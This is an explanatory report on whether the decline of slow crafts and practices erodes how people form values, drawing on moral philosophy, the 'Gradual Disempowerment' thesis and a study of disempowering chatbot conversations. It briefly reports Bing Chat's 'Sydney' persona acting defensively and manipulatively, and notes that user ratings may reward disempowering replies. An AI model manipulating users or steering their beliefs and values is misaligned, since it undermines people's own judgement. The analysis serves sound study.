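# Whether losing slow human practices weakens the sources of future human values

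## What the worry is, and how a practice could form values

A person who takes up the guitar spends the first weeks on finger positions and usually cannot get through a whole song. Some years later, the same person notices things they could not hear at first, such as a slightly flat string, a chord change that drags, or a phrase that is correct but dull. They developed this sense of good and bad playing by playing, not from a teacher's list of rules, and it now shapes what they want to play next. A joiner learns to recognize a tight joint in much the same way. Several philosophers have thought that people acquire some of their values like this, by doing slow and difficult things together. Machines have been taking over such work for more than two centuries. The question is whether people who hand the work to a machine also lose a way of forming and changing their values, and how much that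 would matter for the values of later generations.

In this report, a slow practice is a shared activity that takes long learning and many deliberate steps, and has standards its participants recognise. A value is something a person or group treats as worth wanting, protecting or living by, such as honest workmanship, and not just a preference of the moment. Value formation is the process by which people come to hold a new value. Cultural evolution is the change in a culture as people copy ideas, skills and values from one another, alter them, and keep or drop them. Much of what practitioners pass on is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that they cannot fully put into words and that others pick up mainly by working alongside them. Displacement happens when a practice loses its ordinary role because another method does the work more cheaply or better.

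Keeping old values, forming new ones, and improving them are different things. When a workshop teaches an indifferent apprentice to care about tight joints, the workshop is keeping a value and the apprentice is forming one. People confuse the two because the same work can do both. Occasionally a workshop comes to care about something that nobody in the trade cared about before, and then the value is new to everyone. Deciding whether the change is an improvement requires some standard for judging it. A practice could be excellent at keeping values and very bad at forming them, or could form many values that are worse than the old ones.

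### The four steps

For displacement to weaken the sources of future values, four claims have to hold together:

1. Taking part in the practice gives people values they did not have before.
2. Those values spread beyond the people who take part.
3. Displacement ends the practice or pushes it to the margins.
4. Nothing else takes over its role, and the loss is hard to reverse.

If each of the four claims is 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24 percent. A practice may shape its members deeply but leave everyone else unaffected, in which case its end is a loss to them but matters little to the wider culture. It may survive as a pastime after losing its market, or its members may carry their values into some other activity. Each claim also needs different evidence. Testing step 1 requires knowing what participants cared about before and after,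 and testing step 2 requires knowing what outsiders took up from them. Step 3 mostly requires counting who still does the work and on what terms. Step 4 is the hardest to check, because it requires looking at everything people did instead. Machines displaced wheelwrights long before computers existed, and that AI differs in kind from those machines is a separate claim.

### How taking part could change what people value

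The guitar example comes from *Thick practices for AI tools*, a 2025 essay for software designers on the forum LessWrong. It sorts tools by the kind of practice that grows up around them. A calculator supports a thin practice. Users learn it in days, gain little from years of further use, and have no reason to call one use beautiful and another ugly. A guitar supports a thick practice, which takes years to learn and has recognisable experts, a jargon for good and bad work, and local traditions, such as flamenco and classical, that partly disagree about posture, technique and what good music is.

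Learners of a thick practice acquire both know-how, the ability to carry out the movements, and what the author calls know-what, the taste that tells good work from bad. The two can develop at different speeds. A guitarist learning a familiar song knows exactly how it should sound long before being able to play it. Beginning programmers, by contrast, can write code but cannot see that it is bad until the project becomes too tangled to repair, and they develop a taste for clean code through such failures. Technique then shapes what learners aim for. The essay quotes the musician Jacob Collier, who says "the technique will give your ears ideas".

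So far this explains taste, but taste in guitar playing is far from a value someone lives by. The essay connects the two with two arguments, neither of them strong. The author first argues that years of practice show that the practitioner now values the practice above anything else they could have done with that time. But those years may equally show that the people who already cared were the ones who kept going. The author also suggests that mastery can change the values a person applies elsewhere in life, and points out that "I am a musician" can be as important to how someone describes themselves as "I am a parent". This suggests that a practice can become part of someone's identity, but it isn't a comparison of anyone's values before and after mastery.

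The essay also gives examples of step 2. Software developers devised the Scrum method for their own projects, and it later spread to manufacturing and marketing. "Mindfulness" entered English in 1881 as a translation of a Buddhist term and became popular a century later. These examples show that words and methods spread, but it is harder to tell whether values spread with them, since a marketing department can adopt Scrum without adopting any of the developers' values. Free software is a better example, because its activists argue for their values in politics and write working programs in which outsiders can see those values applied.

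Alasdair MacIntyre's theory is older and more exact, and it covers character as well as taste. *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from chapter 14 of *After Virtue*, defines a practice as a complex, established, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people achieve goods internal to the activity and extend both their abilities and their ideas of what the activity is for. Chess, football, architecture, farming and physics qualify, but throwing a football with skill, bricklaying and planting turnips do not. This definition is narrower than the one given above for a slow practice. Spinning yarn by hand might well fail MacIntyre's test, so his conclusions do not automatically apply to every trade that machines have displaced.

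His example of how someone comes to care is a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to play chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy a week for playing and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and plays so that winning is difficult but possible. While candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if cheating works. In time the child may find other reasons to play, in the game's particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. A child who cheats after that is cheating himself or herself. Candy is an external good, like money and prestige, and there is always some way to get it other than playing chess. Internal goods are those that a person can have, and fully recognise, only by taking part in the practice.

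MacIntyre holds that people without the relevant experience are incompetent judges of a practice's internal goods, so a society that has stopped a practice will have few people who can tell what it has lost. But he allows that someone "willing to learn systematically what the painter has to teach" can judge painting too. An educated audience can therefore hold some of a practice's values without practising, which is one way step 2 could work.

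Practices bear on character because, on MacIntyre's view, nobody reaches internal goods without justice, courage and honesty. Learners have to hear the truth about their own failures, give other practitioners their due, and take risks. Sinnicks (2014), in *Practices, governance, and politics*, describes practices as "schools" of the virtues. MacIntyre's argument supports the weaker claim that a practice needs some honest members. It leaves open whether the practice made them honest or they arrived that way. He grants that a great violinist can be vicious, relying on the virtues of everyone else. In the chess story, a value forms when love of the game replaces candy as the reason to play, but MacIntyre introduces this change with "so we may hope" and does not explain how it happens.

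John Dewey had offered an explanation nearly sixty years earlier, in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). He argued that ends are "foreseen consequences which arise in the course of activity", and rejected the idea that people first have ends and then look for means. For example, people at first throw and shoot without any purpose. They notice the results, like some and dislike others, and from then on throw with a result in mind. Later they set up targets, because targets make throwing more effective and more interesting. Reaching an end, as a sailor reaches a harbour, starts some further activity.

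In adults the process is more deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes its stages. People act mostly from habit. When something blocks a habit, the person stops, works out the problem, imagines ways of acting, and estimates what each would require and lead to. This estimate can change what the person wants as well as how they pursue it. A walker heading to a lake comes to a deep ditch, finds that the only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, remembers having bad balance, and decides that the lake is not so attractive after all. A man who has always bought suits for durability and price needs one for job interviews, so he gives style more weight than usual and ends up caring about it more than he did before.

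Dewey regarded value judgements of this kind as hypotheses that people test by acting on them. A novice and a connoisseur may like the same object, but the connoisseur can point to the features that deserve the liking and has enough experience to trust that nothing further will spoil it. Dewey's account also offers a way to judge whether a changed value is an improvement, which MacIntyre's chess story lacks. People live by the new value and see whether they can accept the consequences.

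If people begin to reflect when an obstacle interrupts a habit, then a machine that removes obstacles also removes occasions for them to reconsider what they want. In *AI as Self-Erasure*, Crawford (2024) describes a father who asked ChatGPT for a wedding toast, got one that was perhaps better than he could have written, and wrote his own anyway. Crawford suggests that the effort of finding the words may show a father more fully what his relationship with his daughter is. The story is a dinner-table anecdote. If Crawford is right, this kind of discovery isn't limited to slow practices, since writing a toast takes no apprenticeship.

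Dewey's own theory supports the same conclusion, because he held that ends keep appearing "as new activities occasion new consequences" and that every gain in natural science makes new aims possible. Using a new machine is also an activity with consequences. Taken literally, the theory implies that a culture would stop forming values only if its members stopped running into results they had to deal with, which would be a much larger change than the end of any one craft.

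It is also puzzling why someone would take up a practice whose value they do not yet see. The philosopher Agnes Callard raised this puzzle with the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that Leiter Reports excerpted in *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018). Her example was a student who takes a music appreciation class and so presumably does not yet see the value of classical music. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) argues that such a student can act on a kind of reason that anticipates an appreciation they do not yet have. On her account, signing up is rational because the student knows that their grasp of the music is defective and feels the need to improve it.

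Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, calls this kind of change aspiration and separates it from self-cultivation. Self-cultivators acquire skills or habits that serve values they already have. Aspirants acquire new values through their own work, unlike people whose values were changed by some event. A joiner who learns dovetails to charge more is a self-cultivator, but another joiner learning the same skill may be an aspirant. Enrolment registers and counts of apprentices do not show which learners were aspirants, so evidence that many people once learned a trade is weak evidence for step 1.

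The process is also gradual. Thomason's review of *Aspiration*, the book where Callard develops the idea, describes the moments of decision as parts of a longer journey that proceeds in fits and starts. Such a journey needs a setting and teachers who already see what the learner cannot.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it changes a person in two ways at once, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. The person learns what the experience is like, which nobody could have conveyed beforehand, and comes away with different core preferences or goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes from Paul the example of tasting durian for the first time, which changes a person only in the first way. People can't learn from a description of its smell how they will value the fruit. Becoming a parent changes a person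 in both ways.

Becoming a parent is an event, but spending twenty years at a workbench is a gradual process. Paul does allow for slow change in the case of love, where people are transformed by decades of coffees and dinners rather than by any single one. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformative experiences arise gradually and cumulatively, and they include bad and mixed experiences. *Thick practices for AI tools* relies on the same extension when it treats mastering an instrument as a transformation spread over years.

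If Paul's argument extends to crafts, people deciding whether to learn a craft or leave it to a machine cannot know what they are giving up, because they have not yet become the people who would value it. Paul's critics think this overstates the ignorance. Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind argues that someone with a good imagination can work it out from babysitting. If they are right, a culture that drops one craft keeps some understanding of it through similar crafts. The critics are least convincing about extreme cases such as gaining a new sense, but most crafts are closer to things people have already done. Losing one craft should therefore matter less than losing many at once.

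MacIntyre, Dewey, Callard and Paul all argue from well-chosen examples, but none of these documents what real apprentices cared about at the start and end of their training, though MacIntyre thought that his scheme "can be tested in particular cases".

### What central heating took away

Borgmann (1984), in *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, gives the fullest description of what goes missing at step 3, using the example of a wood stove. He recalls that heating a house in Montana a hundred years earlier meant felling trees, splitting and stacking the wood and building a fire each morning, and some rooms still stayed cold. But the stove also gave the family a place to gather and each member a job. The mother built the fire, the children kept the firebox full and the father cut the wood. By tending the stove, they learned skills and fidelity to a daily task.

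Borgmann calls such an object a thing, meaning that it is inseparable from the activities and relationships around it. A central heating plant is a device. It supplies only warmth, its "commodity", and does so instantly, everywhere, safely and easily, with the machinery out of sight. People compare a stove with a furnace as sources of warmth, and by that measure the furnace is better. They leave out the activities and relationships around the stove because those were never its purpose.

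Borgmann uses the example of George Sturt, the last in a line of English wheelwrights, who wrote a memoir of the shop. The wheelwrights fitted each wagon to a particular farm's soil, the slope of its hills and the strength of its horses, often to a sixteenth of an inch, and they looked for trees whose natural curve would suit a shaft or a tailboard. Once machines arrived, Sturt found the work "less interesting to the workman, although far more sure in its results". Wages rose, but Sturt thought no wage could buy back the satisfaction that men used to get from close contact with timber and iron. His testimony is moving, but he owned the business, so his memory of kindly feeling between master and men is an employer's. He half concedes this when he writes that the men were still friends, "as I fancied".

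In *Dwelling with Smoke and Fire*, Mansfield reports that some people remembered life around the hearth, in a single heated room, as horrible, with everyone fighting and getting in each other's way. Mansfield describes central heating as freeing men, women and children to go off to their own parts of the house. Borgmann admits that people often found tending the stove a burden, but he gives less weight to how the work was divided by sex and age. If tending the stove formed values, one of them was probably a belief about which work belongs to mothers.

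Hildebrand, in *Preserving Meaning in an Age of Algorithms and AI*, extends Borgmann's contrast to generative AI. An essay outline or a landscape sketch now arrives finished, as warmth does from central heating, without the inquiry that would have produced it. Hildebrand does not claim to defend the status quo as such, and grants that the trade is a good one for many mental chores, with the calculator as the usual example. The concern is for habits of inquiry and collaboration, through which people sometimes find meanings they were not looking for. This is a forecast based on Borgmann's categories, and it needs cases to support it.

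Borgmann also gives a reason to expect step 4. He argues that devices become too cheap or too intricate to repair, so their users cannot develop skill and care in using them, and even users with an engineering education would understand the machinery only in the abstract. One of his examples was the microcomputer, whose workings were a mystery to many professional programmers. The example has aged badly, because people built a slow practice, programming, on a device whose insides most of them never saw. Programming is one of the central cases of a thick practice in the LessWrong essay, with distinct traditions, long training and a vocabulary for bad work that includes "code smells".

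The essay's author hopes they will do the same with AI, and cites hobbyists who have spent thousands of hours learning how particular language models behave. A commenter objected that such skill may be useless after the next model release. The author answered that computer security specialists already carry a way of thinking from one technology to the next. The author also says that new infrastructure makes thick practices possible, but that building them is separate work someone still has to do.

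### Cruel practices, and practices that only preserve

A practice can teach bad values as well as good ones. MacIntyre lists war, along with flute-playing and geometry, among the practices in which Aristotle looked for excellence, and soldiers can learn contempt for an enemy as well as courage. MacIntyre also writes that entering a practice means accepting the authority of its standards and the inadequacy of one's own performance. This is sensible advice for someone starting on Bartók's last quartets, since a listener who trusts first impressions may never learn to appreciate them. But the same lesson can train a conscript, or a child in somebody else's workshop, simply to obey.

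Dewey illustrated the danger by imagining that generation after generation found targets it had no part in making, and that someone thrust bows into people's hands and kept them shooting in season and out. They would soon think of shooting as an imposition and of hitting the target as a virtue that others demanded of them. *Aims in Education*, a chapter of Dewey's *Democracy and Education*, connects this with inequality. Where social relations are unequal, some people have their aims dictated by others, and what they nominally aim at serves ends that are not theirs. In any historical case, it is therefore useful to check whether the people doing the work had a hand in setting its standards, because a master and a child on piece rates could work in the same room for years and learn quite different things.

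The objection is consistent with step 1, because a practice that teaches cruelty or servility does give people values. But it removes the presumption that the end of a practice is bad. The end of a servile practice might benefit the people in it, so we need to know which values were at stake, and whose, before calling the change a loss.

MacIntyre's theory may also explain how people keep standards better than it explains how they arrive at new ones. His beginner submits to "the best standards realized so far", and if everyone in a practice did only that, its standards would never change. He does say that standards are open to criticism and that a practice's goals change over its history. His example is portrait painting. Medieval painters made a saint's face as an icon and did not consider whether it looked like the saint. Some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters pursued likeness.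 Rembrandt then painted likenesses that were also icons, of a kind nobody had conceived before. Turner did something comparable for the seascape, and W. G. Grace for batting in cricket. MacIntyre says each achievement enriched everyone in the practice.

These examples show new standards arising inside practices but do not explain why they arise. The definition of a practice makes this omission easy to miss, because an activity counts as a practice only if it extends its participants' ideas of their ends. Dewey attributes new standards to results that people did not expect, but people can encounter such results without a master or a long apprenticeship. Callard and Paul mostly explain how one person comes to a value that other people already hold.

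So the argument that slow practices pass values on to newcomers is much stronger than the argument that they originate them. A few teachers and willing pupils may be enough to keep an old standard alive after the market for the work has gone. It is more doubtful that hobbyists can arrive at a standard nobody held before. If Dewey is right that new ends come from unexpected results, hobbyists may see too few of them, because a wagon kept in a museum is never driven on a hill where it might break. To support the whole worry, a case would have to show practitioners reaching a value their own teachers lacked, and people outside the trade adopting it.

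## What gradual disempowerment says about culture and values

Researchers who study the risks of AI have asked what would happen to a whole culture, rather than a single practice, if it no longer needed people to keep it going. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. On their view, all three serve people tolerably well mainly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI fills those roles, the pressure to look after people weakens, and anyone who holds back from replacing people with AI is at a competitive disadvantage.

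### The argument about culture

Kulveit and colleagues take culture to include beliefs, practices, values and every kind of art and media. Following the theory of cultural evolution, they treat it as a population of cultural variants, where a variant is one idea, skill, norm or value that competes with others to be copied. Their argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Cultural variants have always needed human hosts. A recipe, a prayer or an ideology lasted only as long as people used it and passed it on.
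2. This dependence favoured variants that helped their hosts. It also limited the harm that bad ones could do, because a variant that ruins its community tends to disappear with it.
3. AI can take over from people in making culture, in spreading it and in choosing what spreads.
4. So variants can increasingly survive without doing people any good, and the limit on harm weakens.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Printing presses and video cameras changed how culture spread, but people still had to write the books and want to read them.

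"Gradual Disempowerment" relies mainly on the idea that cultural variants, such as crafts, recipes, currency and ways of settling disputes, often spread because they helped the people who adopted them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that plenty of harmful variants also spread, by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion, and claim only that the harm had a limit. That limit is not much comfort, since a destructive ideology reaches it when its believers' community fails. People also steer culture on purpose, by teaching, criticising and moderating what others publish. This protection is gentler, but it too depends on people having a say in what spreads.

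The most concrete example of the third premise is Sydney. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat began to show a volatile, defensive and sometimes manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues treat this as an early case of a variant that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. But people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, so in this case machines joined people in spreading the variant rather than replacing them.

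A separate argument is that AI could speed up cultural change in harmful ways, even if people kept choosing which variants survive. Companies already test versions of their content against each other and keep whichever holds attention longest. AI systems could test far more material and find conspiracy theories or absolutist moral codes that spread well but harm the people who believe them. More immediately appealing alternatives could replace customs that took centuries to balance competing interests. People would also have less time to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural antibodies, the wariness a society acquires through bad experience, as it slowly did with spam email and addictive social media.

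The slowness that matters in this argument is how slowly a whole society copies and adapts, which is different from how slowly a person learns to make a violin. The two could be connected, because a value that people acquire only through a seven-year apprenticeship is unlikely to change completely in a month. Trades that train people this way might therefore slow changes in a society's values, but only if people outside the trade were guided by it. Kulveit and colleagues do not make this argument.

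### Flourishing at the margins

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, which they call relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes more than ever while its influence shrinks. AI systems make most of the entertainment and teaching material, still for human audiences, and human artists work in niches or direct machines. They do not think this is obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be far less able to steer where culture goes next.

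"Gradual Disempowerment" compares the position human culture could end up in to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America today. Indigenous artists have new tools, digital media carry traditional knowledge further than before, and ties between tribes are stronger, so in some ways these cultures are more vibrant than ever. Yet they have little influence over the states around them. The comparison fits the outcome better than the cause, because Indigenous peoples lost their influence largely through conquest and the seizure of their land, not through competition from a cheaper supplier of culture. It does show that a culture can be lively without having much influence, and counting weaving classes or festival visitors measures only how lively it is.

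In absolute disempowerment, people stop both making culture and benefiting from it. Culture might change too fast for anyone to follow, or reach people as entertainment so potent that it overrides their judgement. An ideology hostile to humans could last because it would no longer need human believers. At the extreme, AI systems would make culture mainly for one another.

### The premise that slow practices need

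This argument doesn't depend on slowness or craft. Kulveit and colleagues mention weaving in the paper's section on the economy, alongside washing clothes and arithmetic, as one of the narrow tasks that earlier machines took over while people moved into more complex work. They treat its mechanisation as part of an older pattern of automation that AI may break.

*Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different worry from the loss of slow practices, as two imaginary towns show. In the first, nobody uses AI, and everybody makes up and shares quick songs, jokes and opinions, but nobody has trained at anything for longer than a week. In the second, hundreds of residents build violins and weave by hand at weekends, while AI systems write, select and discuss nearly everything the town reads and hears. The paper gives reasons to worry about the second town but none to worry about the first, where people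 still make and choose all of their culture. Someone who thinks that values come from slow practices would worry more about the first.

Connecting the two worries requires another premise, that people choose among cultural variants using values that come partly from slow practices and that quicker ways of taking part do not supply. If that is true, losing slow practices would change what people select even if they still made and chose everything themselves. Whether the change would be for the worse is a separate question. The added premise combines three of the four steps, namely that practices form values, that these values spread, and that nothing else can replace the practices. The theory of gradual disempowerment provides no evidence for this premise, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

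The theory does offer a mechanism for the remaining step, the end of the practice. Once people expect a machine to take over a task, firms and workers have less reason to invest in learning it, so training can shrink before the machine can do the task well. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. People may still learn a skill that takes a week, because they lose little if the machine replaces them. But someone considering a seven-year training has to guess what the work will be worth long after the training ends, so the slowest practices should lose beginners first.

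### Memetic capture

A later paper, *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), comes closer to the missing premise. Its title refers to a process in which AI agents gradually displace the ways communities produce, select, transmit and contest their culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and people can no longer tell. Sahoo describes three ways this can happen. AI-made work can outcompete human work on cost and personalisation, and recommendation systems can determine which ideas reach whom. AI companions, tutors, therapists and debating partners can also replace the people someone would otherwise have argued with about what matters.

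Sahoo considers this loss of human partners the most profound of the three, and it is the one that concerns how values form. It would apply to a workshop, where a learner spends years beside people who care about the work, but it would apply equally to an argument in a pub, so it doesn't make slow practices especially important.

The most distinctive claim in Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* is that cultural loss keeps people from noticing it. People notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops counting, but culture shapes what they want, so a change in culture may just feel like wanting something else. Taken strictly, this claim can't be tested by asking people, because contentment would count as a sign of capture. It is also overstated, because people often complain about cultural change. George Sturt, who had learned wheelwrighting before the machines came, could describe in detail what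 had been lost. The claim is more plausible a generation later, when nobody left has done the work.

Sahoo proposes to track the process with an index, a weighted average of four scores for how much widely consumed culture people make, how many decisions they make about its distribution, how much they deal with one another rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is compared with local human culture. None of these scores measures depth or length of training. The town of quick songs would do well on the first three, which again shows that this literature is about who takes part in culture rather than how they do it.

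### What people hand over to a chatbot

Both of these papers are conceptual, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in real conversations in *Who's in Charge?*. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

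The ratings covered three dangers. A conversation might distort what the user believes about the world. The user might hand moral judgements over to the assistant, for example by asking it who was right in a quarrel. Or the user might hand over actions that ought to express their own values, such as messages to a partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common was distorted belief, in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent), and the other two each occurred in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle included a moderate or severe case of any kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

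These figures count conversations that could disempower someone. Visible signs that it had happened were rarer still, at 0.048 percent for distorted beliefs and 0.018 percent for actions. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back with regrets such as "it wasn't me". No such signs appeared for value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none had shifted, because a shift would be visible only if the user noticed it and mentioned it in the same conversation.

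Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear because the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so developers who train models on such ratings may reward the behaviour that Sharma and colleagues warn about.

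For slow practices, the study's definition of disempowerment matters more than the rates it reports. Under that definition, people are disempowered when their beliefs are inaccurate, when their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or when their actions do not fit their values. The study explicitly excludes losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS. A lost skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters or to act accordingly. This is sensible for rating conversations, but it starts from the values a person already has. Someone who never learned to navigate, and so never came to care about navigating well, has lost nothing by this measure, even though the worry about slow practices is about such people.

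Conversation records also cannot show whether writing with an assistant narrows the range of views people express. To find that out, researchers would have to give an assistant to some writers but not others and compare what the two groups wrote.

### Objections to the thesis, and the answers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, Tom Davidson accepts one of its main points, that cultural evolution has so far stayed within limits that kept people productive and alive. He agrees that AI could remove those limits, but he expects people to keep control of culture through money, because those who own capital will decide what sells even if AI supplies everything people read and watch. He also expects that people exploited by AI will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy the people who are flourishing.

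*Gradual Disempowerment* partly answers this in a footnote, which observes that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. If AI systems make most of the culture, they help determine what customers want, so customers' spending becomes a weaker check. Davidson's point about imitation is harder to dismiss, because people don't have to be wise consumers to copy whoever is doing well. Imitation works as a check when the harm is visible. Someone who watches short videos for ten hours a day will soon look worse off to the neighbours. But a violin-maker who leaves the craft for a better-paid job will look better off, and if MacIntyre is right that only people with experience of a practice can judge its internal goods, the neighbours won't see what the violin-maker has lost.

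David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, discussed ownership in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Kings who had once owned everything became figureheads. These cases show that owners can lose control. They are weaker examples of people losing power without noticing, since other people gained what the lords and kings lost, and the English crown yielded power only after a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

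Davidson also objects more broadly that the convincing versions of the story all depend on something else going wrong. Either AI systems are misaligned, meaning they do not pursue what people want, or a few people gain power and keep it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit replies by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. A powerful company or a government will probably have built it, and by then weaker AI systems will already have changed how that institution works and what it rewards. The objection also matters less for culture than for the thesis as a whole, because if a few hundred owners controlled what everybody else read and heard, most people would still have lost their part in forming common values.

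There is also a case for waiting, since a gradual problem leaves time to study it as it unfolds and to get help from AI. Davidson adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement, because people can be selfish and closed-minded. Others trust existing institutions to cope. Kulveit notes that when people hear about the loss of economic power, they say the state will redistribute income, and when they hear about the state, they say culture and democracy will restrain it. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture are all coming to rely less on people at the same time.

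That is a good answer to people who count on some other institution, but it doesn't defeat the case for waiting, which depends on how much people could still put right later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Waiting is riskiest for practices that consist largely of tacit knowledge, because this knowledge can disappear when the last people who have it die.

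Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the sociological objection that gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse. In practice, people interpret a new technology, argue about it and organise for and against it, and countries take different paths. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

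Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They expect resisters to lose out to competitors who do not resist, and they expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of the profits on changing policy and public opinion. They also propose taxes, mandatory human oversight and cultural norms against overly autonomous AI, so they do not regard the outcome as fixed, though they think such limits would mostly buy time. The disagreement is about how often resistance succeeds against competition. One of Jedlička's own examples, the development of weapons from muzzle-loading guns to the atomic bomb, looks like a case where competition won. Craft revivals are another form of resistance, so their record is also evidence of how often resistance succeeds.

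### Values that freeze and values that drift

These arguments matter most if the changes last for generations. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values is so entrenched that nobody can revise it, a danger that the philosopher William MacAskill has done much to publicise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates it with a hypothetical in which people trained influential AI systems in the 1960s. Those systems would have had worse moral defects than today's, and many people at the time would have seen no problem. People today, like people in the 1960s, cannot tell which of their values their grandchildren will reject.

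The economist Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite worry. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise his argument, modern societies have lost much of the feedback that used to select cultural variants good for human welfare, so culture drifts and could eventually do catastrophic, though not necessarily existential, harm. This feedback needs many separate communities, some of which fail because of ruinous customs while others survive. If Hanson is right, the second premise of *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a protection that had weakened before AI arrived. AI would then have less protection left to remove, but people would also have less reason to think that culture was safe to begin with.

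A slow practice, such as a trade with demanding teachers and old standards, resists drift almost by design. It is less clear that slow practices help against lock-in, because the case that they pass values on is stronger than the case that they produce new ones. A guild that admitted only people who accepted its standards could even help lock those standards in.

In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher proposes studying changes of this kind systematically. An axiology is an account of what is good and bad, and for whom. Danaher complains that people who think about the future often imagine enormous changes in technology but hardly any in values. Danaher suggests mapping the sets of values a civilisation could hold and working out what might move it from one to another, which is closer to scenario planning than to forecasting. The three basic changes are adding or dropping a good, widening or narrowing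 the circle of beings whose interests count, and changing how goods are ranked. When a craft ends, people might stop valuing good workmanship, or they might still value it but rank it below convenience. Researchers who asked only whether people value good workmanship would miss the change in ranking.

Danaher attributes such changes to new ideas and new material conditions, and expects each to influence the other. People's values affect what they build and do, which can in turn change how they rank and understand those values. This is close to Dewey's view, but applied to a whole society.

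One of Danaher's examples suggests that values can improve when machines take over human work. Danaher thinks it is probably no accident that slavery was legally abolished after the Industrial Revolution was under way, since machines removed some of the need for slave labour. The timing alone proves little, and mechanised spinning also increased demand for the cotton that enslaved people grew. But if Danaher is even partly right, displacement helped extend moral concern to more people, which was a far larger benefit to the wider world than most crafts have provided.

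Danaher points out that nobody can run an experiment on a whole civilisation. That leaves history, small psychological studies, and comparisons between communities that live differently, which can serve as natural experiments. The ideal test of whether daily work forms values would compare communities that do different kinds of work but share a language, a religion and a government, and whose members did not choose their work.

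## Rice farms, ploughs and paid jobs: evidence that daily work forms values

In the 1950s the Chinese government unintentionally came close to running that test when it founded two state farms in northern Ningxia and sent people to work on them. The farms are 56 kilometres apart: Lianhu, which grows rice, and Qukou, which grows wheat. About sixty years later, *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) compared the farmers.

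### Two farms near the Yellow River

Talhelm and Dong tested the rice theory of culture. Paddy rice needs irrigation networks and about twice as much labour as wheat, so rice farmers depend heavily on their neighbours. They have exchanged labour in places as far apart as Japan and Sierra Leone. According to the theory, this dependence made rice-growing societies more collectivistic, meaning that people have tight ties and strong duties within close relationships, not that they are kinder to everybody. Southern China grows rice and northern China grows wheat, but the two regions also differ in climate, history and family institutions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the crop.

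The two farms are much more alike, with almost the same temperatures, rainfall and acreage. They belonged to the same state body, which moved both from collective to family profits within months of each other. Hardly anyone had farmed either site before. Most of the wheat farm lies 50 to 100 metres above the Yellow River, too high to irrigate cheaply, and this small difference in height determined which crop each farm could grow.

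Officials sent ordinary citizens, army veterans and, later, educated young people from the cities to the farms, and do not seem to have matched anyone to a crop. In 1960, for example, they brought in young people from Zhejiang, a rice-growing province, and sent nearly equal numbers to each farm. Talhelm and Dong tested 234 farmers in 2017, 104 on the rice farm and 130 on the wheat farm. Only one of them was born in a province that mostly grows rice.

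Nearly three quarters of these farmers had grown up on the farms. Their parents or grandparents were the ones assigned almost randomly, so the study compares whole lives spent in two communities rather than the effects of taking up a job as an adult. Records of who was sent also don't show who later left. If people who disliked close cooperation tended to leave the rice farm, the farmers who stayed would look more collectivistic even if growing rice had changed nobody.

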